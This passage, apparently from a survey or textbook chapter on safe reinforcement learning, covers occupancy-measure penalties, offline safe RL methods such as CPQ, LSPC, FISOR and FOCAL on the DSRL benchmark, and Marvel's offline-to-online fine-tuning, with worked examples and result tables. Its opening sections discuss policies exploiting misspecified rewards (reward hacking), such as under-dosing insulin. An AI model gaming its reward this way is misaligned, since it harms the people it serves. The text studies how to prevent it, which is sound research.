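Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to comparing actions because small changes in action can lead to very different states. They propose penalising differences in the states the policy visits instead. Their work concerns rewards that omit part of what the designer wants, such as a task reward without a safety cost.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step, one policy gave slightly less insulin than a standard treatment policy. Its actions were almost indistinguishable from the standard ones, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

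This is consistent with the KL bound, because small divergences add up. Suppose the standard dose averages 1 unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new policy lowers the average to 0.95. The divergence is 0.005 nats per dose. Over 1,000 doses, random variation mostly cancels out but the reduction accumulates, so the patient receives 50 units less in total, about three standard deviations below the usual total. The total divergence is 5 nats, and the bound then allows the chance of a violation to rise from 0.1% to about 80%.

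Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\beta(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as before, each visit adds 99 to the average inside this formula but only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to a KL divergence. The formula therefore penalises visits to previously rare states much more heavily.

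Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the one used in training and $\rho$ their correlation under the base policy $\beta$. If $G$ is the policy's improvement over $\beta$ in true reward and $\tilde G$ its improvement in training reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under $\beta$, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\beta)}\Big).$$

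With $\rho = 0.8$, $\tilde G = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With a divergence of 1, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no improvement. The paper also shows that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee in general.

The table gives median true rewards from five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

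| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse seen without a penalty. With the action penalty, results were barely better than the base policy's in the pandemic task and slightly worse in the glucose task. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in every task, though the two penalties gave similar results in the traffic task.

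The occupancy penalty has some limitations as a safety measure. The theorem is about average true reward, so it doesn't rule out rare accidents that hardly affect the average. A correlation measured on accident-free behaviour also doesn't show how the training reward treats accidents. The method has to run the new policy to find out where it goes, and it trains a second network to estimate the divergence, so early training needs a simulator or another place where mistakes are safe.

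A better policy may also have to visit new states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploits a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. A penalty for diverging from the safe policy is useful only if, at the chosen weight, the third policy scores highest. Suppose the policies' observed rewards are 10, 20 and 14, and their divergences from the safe policy are 0, 4 and 2. The third policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 2, and beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 3, so no weight works. In many of the paper's tests, no suitable weight existed either.

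## When the recorded behaviour is partly unsafe

Staying close to recorded behaviour protects a robot only if the recorded behaviour is safe. A company's driving data, for example, may come from both careful and reckless drivers, and a policy that stays close to all of it also stays close to the driving that caused accidents.

Suppose half of the recorded trips come from careful drivers and have a cost of 2 each, while the other half come from reckless drivers and have a cost of 20 each. A policy that imitates the data perfectly has an average cost of 11. To meet a limit of 5, it can drive recklessly on at most one trip in six, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.24 nats per trip from the recorded mixture. If the engineers allow only 0.1 nats, the lowest achievable average cost is about 7, so no policy satisfies both requirements.

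Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to the obvious approach of adding a safety critic and a cost limit to an algorithm that stays near its data. When they tried this with one such algorithm, the multipliers for staying near the data and for meeting the cost limit rose alternately and outweighed the reward.

Deleting the reckless trips would remove the conflict, but also some of the most rewarding behaviour, much of which may be harmless. For example, a driver who speeds through town may also know the quickest route. The best policy would combine the safe parts of the reckless and careful trips.

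### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides over 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. The benchmark, DSRL, has the same name as the unrelated method for steering diffusion policies. The tasks fall into three groups. Safety-Gymnasium has wheeled and walking robots, Bullet-Safety-Gym has similar tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive simulates driving.

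To get varied data, Liu and colleagues trained several constrained algorithms on each task while changing the cost limit. They then discarded trajectories whose reward and cost nearly duplicated those of many others. The remaining data cover a wide range of behaviour but contain far more accidents than a company's ordinary records would. On three tasks that Keswani and colleagues examined, fewer than 3% of the trajectories had zero cost.

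The benchmark rescales both results. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded returns for a task, and $d$ is the cost limit, then

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{d},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

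Liu and colleagues average the normalised cost over three limits, such as 20, 40 and 80, which can hide a failure at the strictest limit. A policy with a cost of 30 per episode has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at these limits. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the limit of 20 by 50%.

### What selecting the data achieves by itself

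Liu and colleagues also tested plain imitation twice, once on all the recordings and once on only those whose total cost was within the limit. Because the algorithm was the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the data. The third row of the table shows BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier on cost, trained on all the recordings.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
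|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all recordings | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Imitation, safe recordings only | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.74 | 3.11 | 0.54 | 2.05 |

On these data, choosing which recordings to imitate improved safety far more than penalising cost did. Selection cut the cost by about three quarters in every group. BCQ, which used a cost signal and a multiplier meant to enforce the limit, had about the same cost as imitating every recording.

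Imitating only the safe recordings reduced reward by 19% to 57%. In Liu and colleagues' results, it still exceeded the cost limit on seven of the 38 tasks, although they describe it as staying below the limit on all of them. On one MetaDrive task, its normalised cost was 3.25. One likely reason is that small imitation errors lead the policy into states that the safe recordings don't cover. Recordings labelled "safe" can also contain unsafe steps, up to 80 of them when the limit is 80.

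An engineer who changes the limit has to select the recordings again and retrain. If very few recordings meet the new limit, there may be too little left to imitate.

### Making unfamiliar actions count as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own method, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), drops the separate requirement to stay near the data. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, so that a single cost limit deals with both problems:

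1. An encoder trained on the recordings converts each action that the policy proposes into a distribution over latent vectors. If this distribution is too far from the standard normal, the action counts as unfamiliar, and training pushes its predicted cost towards 1.5 times the limit.
2. The reward critic learns from the target
$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}\big(Q^c(s',a') \le d\big)\, Q^r(s',a'),$$
where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. An unsafe next action therefore contributes nothing.
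3. The policy maximises the same product, $\mathbb{1}\big(Q^c(s,a) \le d\big)\, Q^r(s,a)$.

Suppose the cost limit is 5. A careful recorded action has a predicted cost of 3 and a predicted reward of 6, while a reckless recorded action has a predicted cost of 9 and a predicted reward of 10. For an action that nobody recorded, the critics guess a cost of 1 and a reward of 12. The first step raises that guessed cost to 7.5, which is over the limit. The values of the careful, reckless and unrecorded actions become 6, 0 and 0, so the policy chooses the careful action.

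Giving forbidden actions a value of zero penalises them only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If each step has a reward of −1, as in SAFER's grasping tasks, zero would often be higher than the value of a safe action. The engineer would first have to shift the rewards so that none are negative.

The rule also depends heavily on accurate cost predictions. If an action's true cost is 5.5 but the critic predicts 4.9, the action keeps its whole reward. If the critic overestimates the cost of every action, all the values are zero and the policy can't rank the actions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their test for unfamiliar actions sometimes flags familiar ones. Their proof that training raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit covers only actions that have some probability in the data, so it leaves out those that nobody took.

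In their experiments, CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than the alternatives on three walking and running robots. Half the data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one, and the cost was the torque that the motors applied. Torque produces a cost at every step, which may be easier for the critic to predict than an occasional collision. CPQ was much less reliable on DSRL. Its normalised cost reached 12.5 on one button-pressing task, while on MetaDrive it was safe but earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the predicted cost, which make a policy unsafe when the prediction is too low and overly cautious when it is too high.

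### A latent range built from low-cost actions

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the safety information into a decoder instead. Their method, LSPC, first trains a safety critic by implicit Q-learning. It then trains an encoder and decoder to reproduce the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$\exp\big(\lambda\,(V^c(s) - Q^c(s,a))\big),$$

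where $V^c(s)$ is the predicted cost from state $s$ and $\lambda$ is a fixed setting. With $\lambda = 1$, an action whose predicted cost is 3 below $V^c(s)$ gets a weight of 20, and one that is 3 above it gets a weight of 0.05. The decoder therefore learns mainly from the cheaper actions in each state, wherever they occur, and can use the harmless parts of a reckless trip.

In the second stage, Koirala and colleagues freeze the decoder and train a policy to choose latent vectors that bring high reward. Each component of these vectors must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, much as in SAFER. LSPC requires costs instead of the separate sets of safe and unsafe examples that SAFER uses. It also omits the term that pushed a likelihood towards zero and made SAFER's training diverge.

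Like SAFER, it can still leave dangerous actions near the centre of the latent space, such as driving straight into an obstacle that the recorded drivers passed on the left or the right. The second stage optimises only for reward, so it may choose such an action if that gives the quickest route.

Koirala and colleagues prove that the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}\Big),$$

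where $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step and the two $\varepsilon$ terms bound KL divergences. One is the divergence of the learned policy from the safe policy that the decoder represents, and the other is the divergence of that safe policy from the best one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_m = 1$, the fraction is 20,000, but the discounted cost can never exceed 100. If the two divergences are equal, each has to be below about 0.00001 nats before the bound gives any information.

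### Separating avoidable from unavoidable danger

CPQ and LSPC both predict a total cost. FISOR, introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), instead classifies states by whether any policy starting there could still avoid every future violation. States where this is possible are called feasible, and the rest are the dead ends from the braking car example.

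Keswani and colleagues use the same division and describe how to learn it. A state gets a hazard value $h(s)$ of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has one. A hazard critic, similar to the reachability critic in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, then estimates the worst value still to come if the robot acts as safely as the data allow:

$$Q^h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\, V^h(s')\big).$$

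The value $V^h(s')$ is close to the lowest $Q^h$ among the actions recorded in $s'$. Training uses the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning, reversed to approximate a minimum instead of a maximum. A state counts as feasible if $V^h(s) \le 0$.

If a violation is certain to happen in $k$ steps, the formula gives $26\gamma^k - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for $k$ up to 324, so an exact critic would detect an unavoidable violation up to 324 steps ahead, compared with six steps under SQRL's default settings.

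In feasible states, FISOR tries to maximise reward without causing a violation. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and tries to reduce future violations. A diffusion policy learns both objectives by imitating the recorded actions with different weights.

The hazard value doesn't distinguish a light contact from a severe crash, so in a dead end the critic favours actions that delay the violation, whether or not they make it less severe. Once the robot is inside a hazard zone, every action has the maximum value of 25, so the values don't favour leaving quickly. Actions with small random risks can also count as feasible, and these risks can add up, as with DEA-RRL. For example, an action with a 3% chance of an immediate violation and an otherwise safe future has a value of −0.23 and counts as feasible.

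### FOCAL's objective and its narrower range near danger

FOCAL, the method that Keswani and colleagues propose, replaces the diffusion policy with an encoder and decoder. For a recorded action $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 - \lambda_r\, Q^r(s,\hat a) \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda_h\, Q^h(s,\hat a),$$

plus the usual penalty on the latent vectors. The first expression applies if both the state and the recorded action are feasible, and the second if neither is. Each example therefore pulls the policy towards higher reward or towards less danger, but never both, and the engineers don't have to set a price of one in terms of the other.

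If a recorded driver swerved into danger from a feasible state, FOCAL leaves that action out of training but keeps the rest of the trip available. This is more selective than deleting whole trajectories, but it depends on the hazard critic to detect the mistake.

The first expression contains no hazard term, so the pull towards reward can carry an action over the edge. If a recorded action has a hazard value of −0.1 and the pull raises it by 0.3, the policy is learning an action that its own critic rates as unsafe. FOCAL therefore checks actions again when the robot acts:

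1. It sets the spread of the latent vectors to $-V^h(s)$, but never below 0.1 or above 1. The spread shrinks as the robot approaches danger.
2. It draws 16 latent vectors with this spread and decodes them.
3. It discards the actions with a positive hazard value and takes the one with the highest predicted reward among the rest. If none remains, it takes the least hazardous.

The actual spread varies less than these nominal values do, because the program also clips every latent component to between −0.5 and 0.5. With a nominal spread of 1, about 62% of the components land exactly on one of these limits, and the actual standard deviation is about 0.43. The spread near danger is therefore about a quarter of the spread away from danger, rather than the nominal tenth.

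Keswani and colleagues compared the adjustable spread with fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the fixed spreads gave normalised costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43, which were all over the limit, while the adjustable spread gave 0.80. On a drone task, the narrowest fixed spread was the least safe, so typical latent vectors were evidently not always the safest. The comparison covers four tasks and doesn't report variation between runs, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

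The final check accounts for only part of FOCAL's safety. With a single candidate action, the check has nothing to choose between, but FOCAL still met the limit on all five tasks where Keswani and colleagues tried this. On a hopping robot, going from one candidate to 16 lowered the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83.

### Results under tighter limits

Keswani and colleagues compared the methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two groups. These limits are stricter than the ones Liu and colleagues used, so the costs below are not comparable with those in the earlier table. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run. CDT is a sequence model that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs and predicts actions to match them.

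| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all recordings | 0.49 | 7.67 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.40 | 3.21 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0.52 | 12.58 | 0.71 | 10.63 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CDT | 0.61 | 3.65 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| CPQ | 0.05 | 11.51 | 0.32 | 5.28 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
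| LSPC | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Imitating all the Safety-Gymnasium recordings produced an average cost of about 77 per episode, against a limit of 10. BCQ's average was higher, but half of its total came from one running-robot task with a normalised cost of 57. Without that task, the average normalised cost was 7.0 for BCQ and 6.4 for imitation.

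CPQ's result on MetaDrive shows why cost and reward have to be read together. Its cars were safe, but their normalised reward was −0.06, lower than that of the worst recorded trajectory. A car that hardly moves could get a similar result.

Only FISOR and FOCAL had an average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. In the first two groups, FOCAL got considerably more reward than FISOR at a similar cost. On MetaDrive, its reward was no higher and its cost was nearly three times as large, though still under the limit. FOCAL was also faster. It took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose diffusion policy removes noise in stages.

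Averages over three runs can hide an unsafe policy. On one of the driving-to-a-goal tasks, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two almost none. An engineer who trained FOCAL only once might have got the unsafe policy. LSPC's result on a swimming robot, 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.07, has the same pattern.

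The comparison comes from FOCAL's developers, who may not have run FISOR themselves. The FISOR rewards they report match those in Koirala and colleagues' paper to two decimal places on 24 of the 26 tasks, and separate training runs would almost never agree that closely.

Koirala and colleagues report that LSPC was safe on average in all three groups, but they used DSRL's looser limits. LSPC doesn't adjust to the limit, and its normalised cost of 0.29 on MetaDrive is about 5 per episode, right at the stricter limit. Much of the apparent disagreement with Keswani and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of limit.

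Their results also help separate the algorithm's contribution from the data's. On MetaDrive, LSPC earned a reward of 0.72, compared with 0.18 for imitating only safe recordings, and its cost was half as high. In the other two groups, the rewards were almost equal (0.40 against 0.38 and 0.54 against 0.52), and LSPC's advantage was a lower cost. Imitating carefully selected recordings is therefore a strong baseline, and Keswani and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

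### Average cost and safety at every state

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still enter hazard zones. State-wise safety forbids this. It requires that, from every feasible state $s$, the policy never causes a violation:

$$V^h_\pi(s) = \max_t h(s_t) \le 0 .$$

A policy that meets this requirement and starts in a feasible state has zero cost, so it satisfies every cost limit. However, a policy can satisfy a given cost limit without meeting the requirement.

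FISOR and FOCAL are trained for state-wise safety, but DSRL measures only average cost. That average was zero (to two decimal places) on only ten of the 26 tasks for FOCAL and seven for FISOR. If the episodes began in feasible states, neither method achieved state-wise safety on its remaining tasks.

Keswani and colleagues also checked the hazard critic against what happened later in each episode. On three tasks, the critic rated the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation. Some of these actions may have been safe and followed by a later mistake, but the test doesn't separate those cases from the critic's errors. The critic also rejected 9% to 32% of safe steps across the five tasks tested.

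The published rates for a task where a car drives in a circle imply that about 970 of the 6,000 tested steps came before a violation. An episode lasts 300 steps, so at least four of the 20 episodes contained a violation. If these four violations each lasted one step, the normalised cost would be only 0.04, and the policy would easily count as safe by the benchmark's measure despite a violation in one episode out of five.

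A dataset can't show for certain whether an escape exists from a state where nobody tried one, so Keswani and colleagues claim no state-wise guarantee for the finished policy.

### When accidents or labels are scarce

DSRL's datasets contain many violations, each with a cost recorded at the step where it happened. Ordinary records contain few accidents and often don't label them. Without any recorded costs, FOCAL's hazard critic would rate every state as feasible, and the final check would reject nothing.

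To come close to this situation, Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL for three walking and running robots on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. All three policies had a cost of zero, but the reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and hardly changed on the third. These trajectories still had average costs between 10 and 19, above the limit of 10, so the experiment shows the effect of having fewer accidents in the data, but not of having very few.

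Reducing the data without changing the mixture had a smaller effect. With a random quarter of the trajectories, FOCAL stayed within the limit on four tasks, although its normalised cost on one of them rose from zero to 0.53.

Wrong labels can do more harm than missing data. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. CPQ's reward dropped sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose. In another test, they removed the most rewarding low-cost trajectories, so that high reward appeared mainly alongside high cost. On the Bullet tasks, this usually led to policies with high reward and high cost.

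A fleet operator may know only which trips went badly, not when or why. *Certified Safety Curation*, which needed only one label per trajectory, suggests that this can be enough to sort recordings when a few features separate the safe from the unsafe. Like SSkP's risk predictor, a method could also look for states that are more common before or during accidents. If tailgating occurs in 80 of 100 bad trips but only 90 of 900 others, the method could assign it a high cost without step-level labels.

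But the same method would assign a high cost to driving at night if most of the bad trips happened after dark. The policy might then avoid night driving but still tailgate during the day. Separating the effect of darkness from that of tailgating requires recordings of safe night trips, or a person who can identify when a trip became dangerous.

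## Improving on the prior without losing its safety

Keeping an agent near recorded behaviour also keeps it away from better behaviour that nobody recorded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an example from network control. In 97% of the logs, a cautious rule makes the decisions and earns an average reward of 16. A policy that imitates the logs is very safe but also earns about 16. To earn more, it has to depart from the rule, and the logs may not show which departures are dangerous.

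### A ceiling that more training can't raise

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the prior allows, $\pi_n$ the agent's policy after $n$ rounds of training, and $\pi^*$ the best safe policy of all. The agent's shortfall has two parts:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n) = \Big[J_r(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_r(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_n)\Big].$$

Training can shrink the second bracket to zero. The first bracket doesn't contain $\pi_n$, so it stays the same however long the agent trains.

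Suppose a robot has to cross a small grid. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. In every recording, the demonstrator went up, across and down again.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | → | → | → | → | ↓ |
| Lower row | start ↑ | never entered | never entered | never entered | goal |

The recorded route takes six moves and earns 4. The direct route takes four moves and would earn 6, so if it is safe, the first bracket is 2.

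All three forms of prior knowledge can produce this ceiling. A decoder that turns every latent action at the start into "up" cannot produce the direct route. A guide that takes over whenever it assigns an action a low probability will block the move to the right every time. An offline algorithm has no recorded outcome for that move, so it is biased against it. PARROT's invertible decoder can produce any action, but if "right" is improbable enough, the agent may never try it.

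Rewarding imitation can have a similar effect. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Online Reinforcement Learning with Meta-Learned Objective from Offline Data* that adding a handcrafted imitation objective restricts the policy to suboptimal behaviour if the data come from a non-expert.

Asking for a higher return doesn't help either. No recording in the grid earned a return of 6, so an engineer who asks a sequence model such as CDT for 6 is asking for something the data don't contain. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that overly ambitious targets can push a policy into regions that the data don't support. Their method makes better use of the safe recordings. If the cost limit is 20 and a recording has a total cost of 12, the method adds 8 to the remaining-cost label at every step, so the recording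 becomes a training example for a budget of 20. The method met the cost limit on 35 of 38 simulated tasks, but it can learn only from routes in the recordings.

### Identical recordings from a safe floor and a dangerous one

Suppose the middle cell of the lower row is either ordinary floor or a pit. Entering the pit counts as one violation but doesn't slow the robot down. If the cell is ordinary floor, the prior lowers the robot's reward by 2 units per episode for no benefit, but if it is a pit, the prior prevents one violation per episode.

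The demonstrator never entered the cell, so the recordings are the same whether or not the cell is safe. Any decoder, guide or penalty computed from them is therefore the same too. An engineer who initially gave the cell an 80% chance of being safe would still give it 80% after a million such recordings.

Knowing how the demonstrator chose the route could change this. Suppose the engineer knows that the demonstrator would take the direct route nine times out of ten if it were safe and never if it had a pit. A single trip along the long route then lowers the probability that the direct route is safe from 80% to 29%. But this conclusion depends on what the engineer knows about the demonstrator, because someone who took the long route out of habit would have produced the same recordings.

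An agent can therefore improve safely only with another source of information about the cell, such as a sensor, a simulator, a person or a cautious trial.

### Fading the penalty

Engineers can reduce the penalty for departing from the prior as training goes on. Suppose the agent chooses once between two routes, and the prior gives the direct route a probability of 1 in 1,000. Under a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$, the best policy chooses each route with probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{\text{return}/\alpha}$.

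| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Probability of the direct route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 96% |

Fading the penalty gives the robot the return it was missing if the cell is safe. But the penalty and the reward are the same when the cell is a pit, so the robot falls in as often as it would have entered the safe cell. The change is also abrupt. Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 has little effect, but after halving it again, to 0.25, the robot usually takes the direct route.

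A separate cost multiplier can make the robot cautious again, but only after the robot has entered the pit. SaGui's fading imitation term has the same problem. Its weight falls while the student's predicted cost is within the limit, and in the grid this happens while the robot is still taking the long route.

### Correcting or retraining the decoder

A residual policy keeps the decoder frozen and adds a small correction to its output:

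$$a = f(z; s) + \delta(s,z), \qquad |\delta(s,z)| \le \kappa .$$

Residual skill policies apply this correction at every step of a skill. The agent can then respond to a pedestrian who appears partway through, which SPiRL's decoder can't do. The correction also lets the agent take actions just outside the decoder's range, up to a limit set by $\kappa$.

In the parked-car example, where any angle below 0° causes a collision, SAFER's latent bound kept the steering between 1.2° and 7.9°. Setting $\kappa = 1°$ widens the range to 0.2°–8.9°, which is still safe. Setting $\kappa = 2°$ lowers the minimum to −0.8°, so the car can hit the parked one. An engineer can't tell which limit is acceptable without knowing the angle at which collisions begin.

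Small corrections can also add up. At 10 metres per second, steering an extra 1° to one side moves an ordinary car more than a metre sideways within two seconds. A small correction can't always reach the better behaviour either. In the grid, for example, the direct route requires a different first move. Residual learning did worse than steering the frozen policy in Nagahisa and colleagues' simulated crowd.

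Fine-tuning the decoder itself can eventually make any action possible. It also undermines safeguards fitted to the old decoder. SAFER's decoder was $a = 4.56 + 1.12z$, with $z$ between −3 and 3. If fine-tuning changes the slope to 1.6, the latent action $z = -3$ is still within the permitted range, but it now steers the car to −0.24° and into the parked car. A risk predictor that takes $z$ as input has the same problem, because the same $z$ now produces a different movement.

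The engineer would have to refit the range and the risk predictor, using labelled examples, after each substantial change to the decoder. A KL penalty towards the old decoder slows the change, but the engineer must again decide when to fade it. A guard that checks the final motor command is easier to maintain, because its input means the same thing before and after fine-tuning.

### Why violations can jump when online learning starts

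In offline-to-online learning, the agent trains on recordings and then continues training in the target task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that this approach is not "a loophole around safety", because the agent has to meet online safety requirements as soon as it collects new data.

Suppose a recorded action near a hazard has a predicted reward of 6 and a cost of 1, while an unrecorded action has a predicted reward of 9 and a true cost of 10. With a multiplier of 0.65, the first is worth $6 - 0.65 = 5.35$ and the second $9 - 6.5 = 2.5$, so the agent should choose the recorded action. But if the critic estimates the unrecorded action's cost as 1, that action appears to be worth 8.35 and the agent takes it. The agent would make the same mistake with a perfect critic if the multiplier started at zero.

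*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* examines both problems. Most recorded steps have no cost, so an offline critic learns to predict very low costs for familiar actions. Offline training also penalises unfamiliar actions by raising their predicted cost, which can discourage exploration. The online algorithm doesn't apply this penalty, so any protection the penalty gave can disappear as the critic changes.

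The offline multiplier is not useful for online learning because the two algorithms use it on different scales. On one task it was about 1,500 offline, while online learning needed about 0.65. At 1,500, reducing the expected number of unsafe steps by 0.01 is worth 15 units of reward, so the agent would barely pursue the task.

Starting the multiplier at zero can also lead to many unsafe steps. Suppose the limit is 20 unsafe steps per episode, the policy takes 70, and the multiplier rises by 0.001 for each step over the limit. The multiplier then rises by 0.05 per update and needs 13 updates to reach 0.65. At three episodes per update, the robot takes 2,730 unsafe steps in that time.

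### Realigning the critics before fine-tuning

Before the agent acts, the paper's method, Marvel, freezes the offline policy and retrains both critics on the same recordings to predict that policy's reward and cost, without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. An extra term raises the critics' estimates for actions the policy is unsure about. Raising the reward critic's estimates encourages exploration.

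On two tasks, the paper compared the critics' ranking of state-action pairs with the results of running the policy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. On CarRun, where a car has to drive fast without leaving a safe zone, realignment raised the cost critic's correlation from −0.43 to 0.49 for recorded pairs, but only from −0.24 to 0.13 for randomly chosen pairs. The critic therefore still ranked unfamiliar actions poorly by cost, and the agent has to try such actions to improve on the recordings.

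Marvel also replaces the slow multiplier update with

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_p\, e + I + K_d\, D\big),$$

where $e$ is the recent excess cost, $I$ accumulates past excesses and $D$ measures how fast the cost is rising. The first term responds immediately, so the multiplier doesn't have to climb from zero. The algorithm increases $K_p$ and the rate at which $I$ grows while the average cost is over the limit, and reduces them when it is under.

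The table gives the average return and cost per episode, with a cost limit of 20. "Early" means after a fifth of the online updates. Plain fine-tuning starts with the offline critics unchanged but uses Marvel's multiplier. The last two rows start from a different offline algorithm, BEAR with a multiplier.

| Task | Offline policy | Plain fine-tuning, early | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
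| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 346 / 22.1 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| BallCircle, from BEAR | 394 / 19.0 | 175 / 101.9 | 621 / 19.2 | 552 / 15.2 |
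| CarRun, from BEAR | 270 / 17.0 | 399 / 38.1 | 410 / 60.0 | 511 / 19.2 |

Plain fine-tuning turned several safe policies into unsafe ones. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the cost rose from 17 to 180.5. On BallCircle, the agent instead became so cautious that it lost two thirds of its return.

In every row, Marvel finished within the cost limit and with a higher return than the offline policy. On CarRun and AntCircle, the initial offline policies were over the limit, and Marvel reduced their cost. On BallCircle, CarCircle and HalfCheetah, the higher return came with higher cost, up to almost the full limit. This is acceptable if the limit reflects how much harm is tolerable, but the BallCircle agent had nearly twice as many unsafe steps as before.

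The paper says that Marvel's cost stays below the limit in all environments, but its results include a cost of 60 on CarRun after 100 updates, three times the limit. The paper also acknowledges that cost may spike when fine-tuning begins. The table can miss such a spike because the agent had run at least 300 episodes by the early measurement.

Realigning both critics mattered. On BallCircle, the final return was 364.7 when Marvel realigned only the reward critic and 64.1 when it realigned only the cost critic. The offline critics were inaccurate but still contained useful information. Training new critics on the recordings instead of starting from the offline ones gave a return of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0.

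### Guided online distillation

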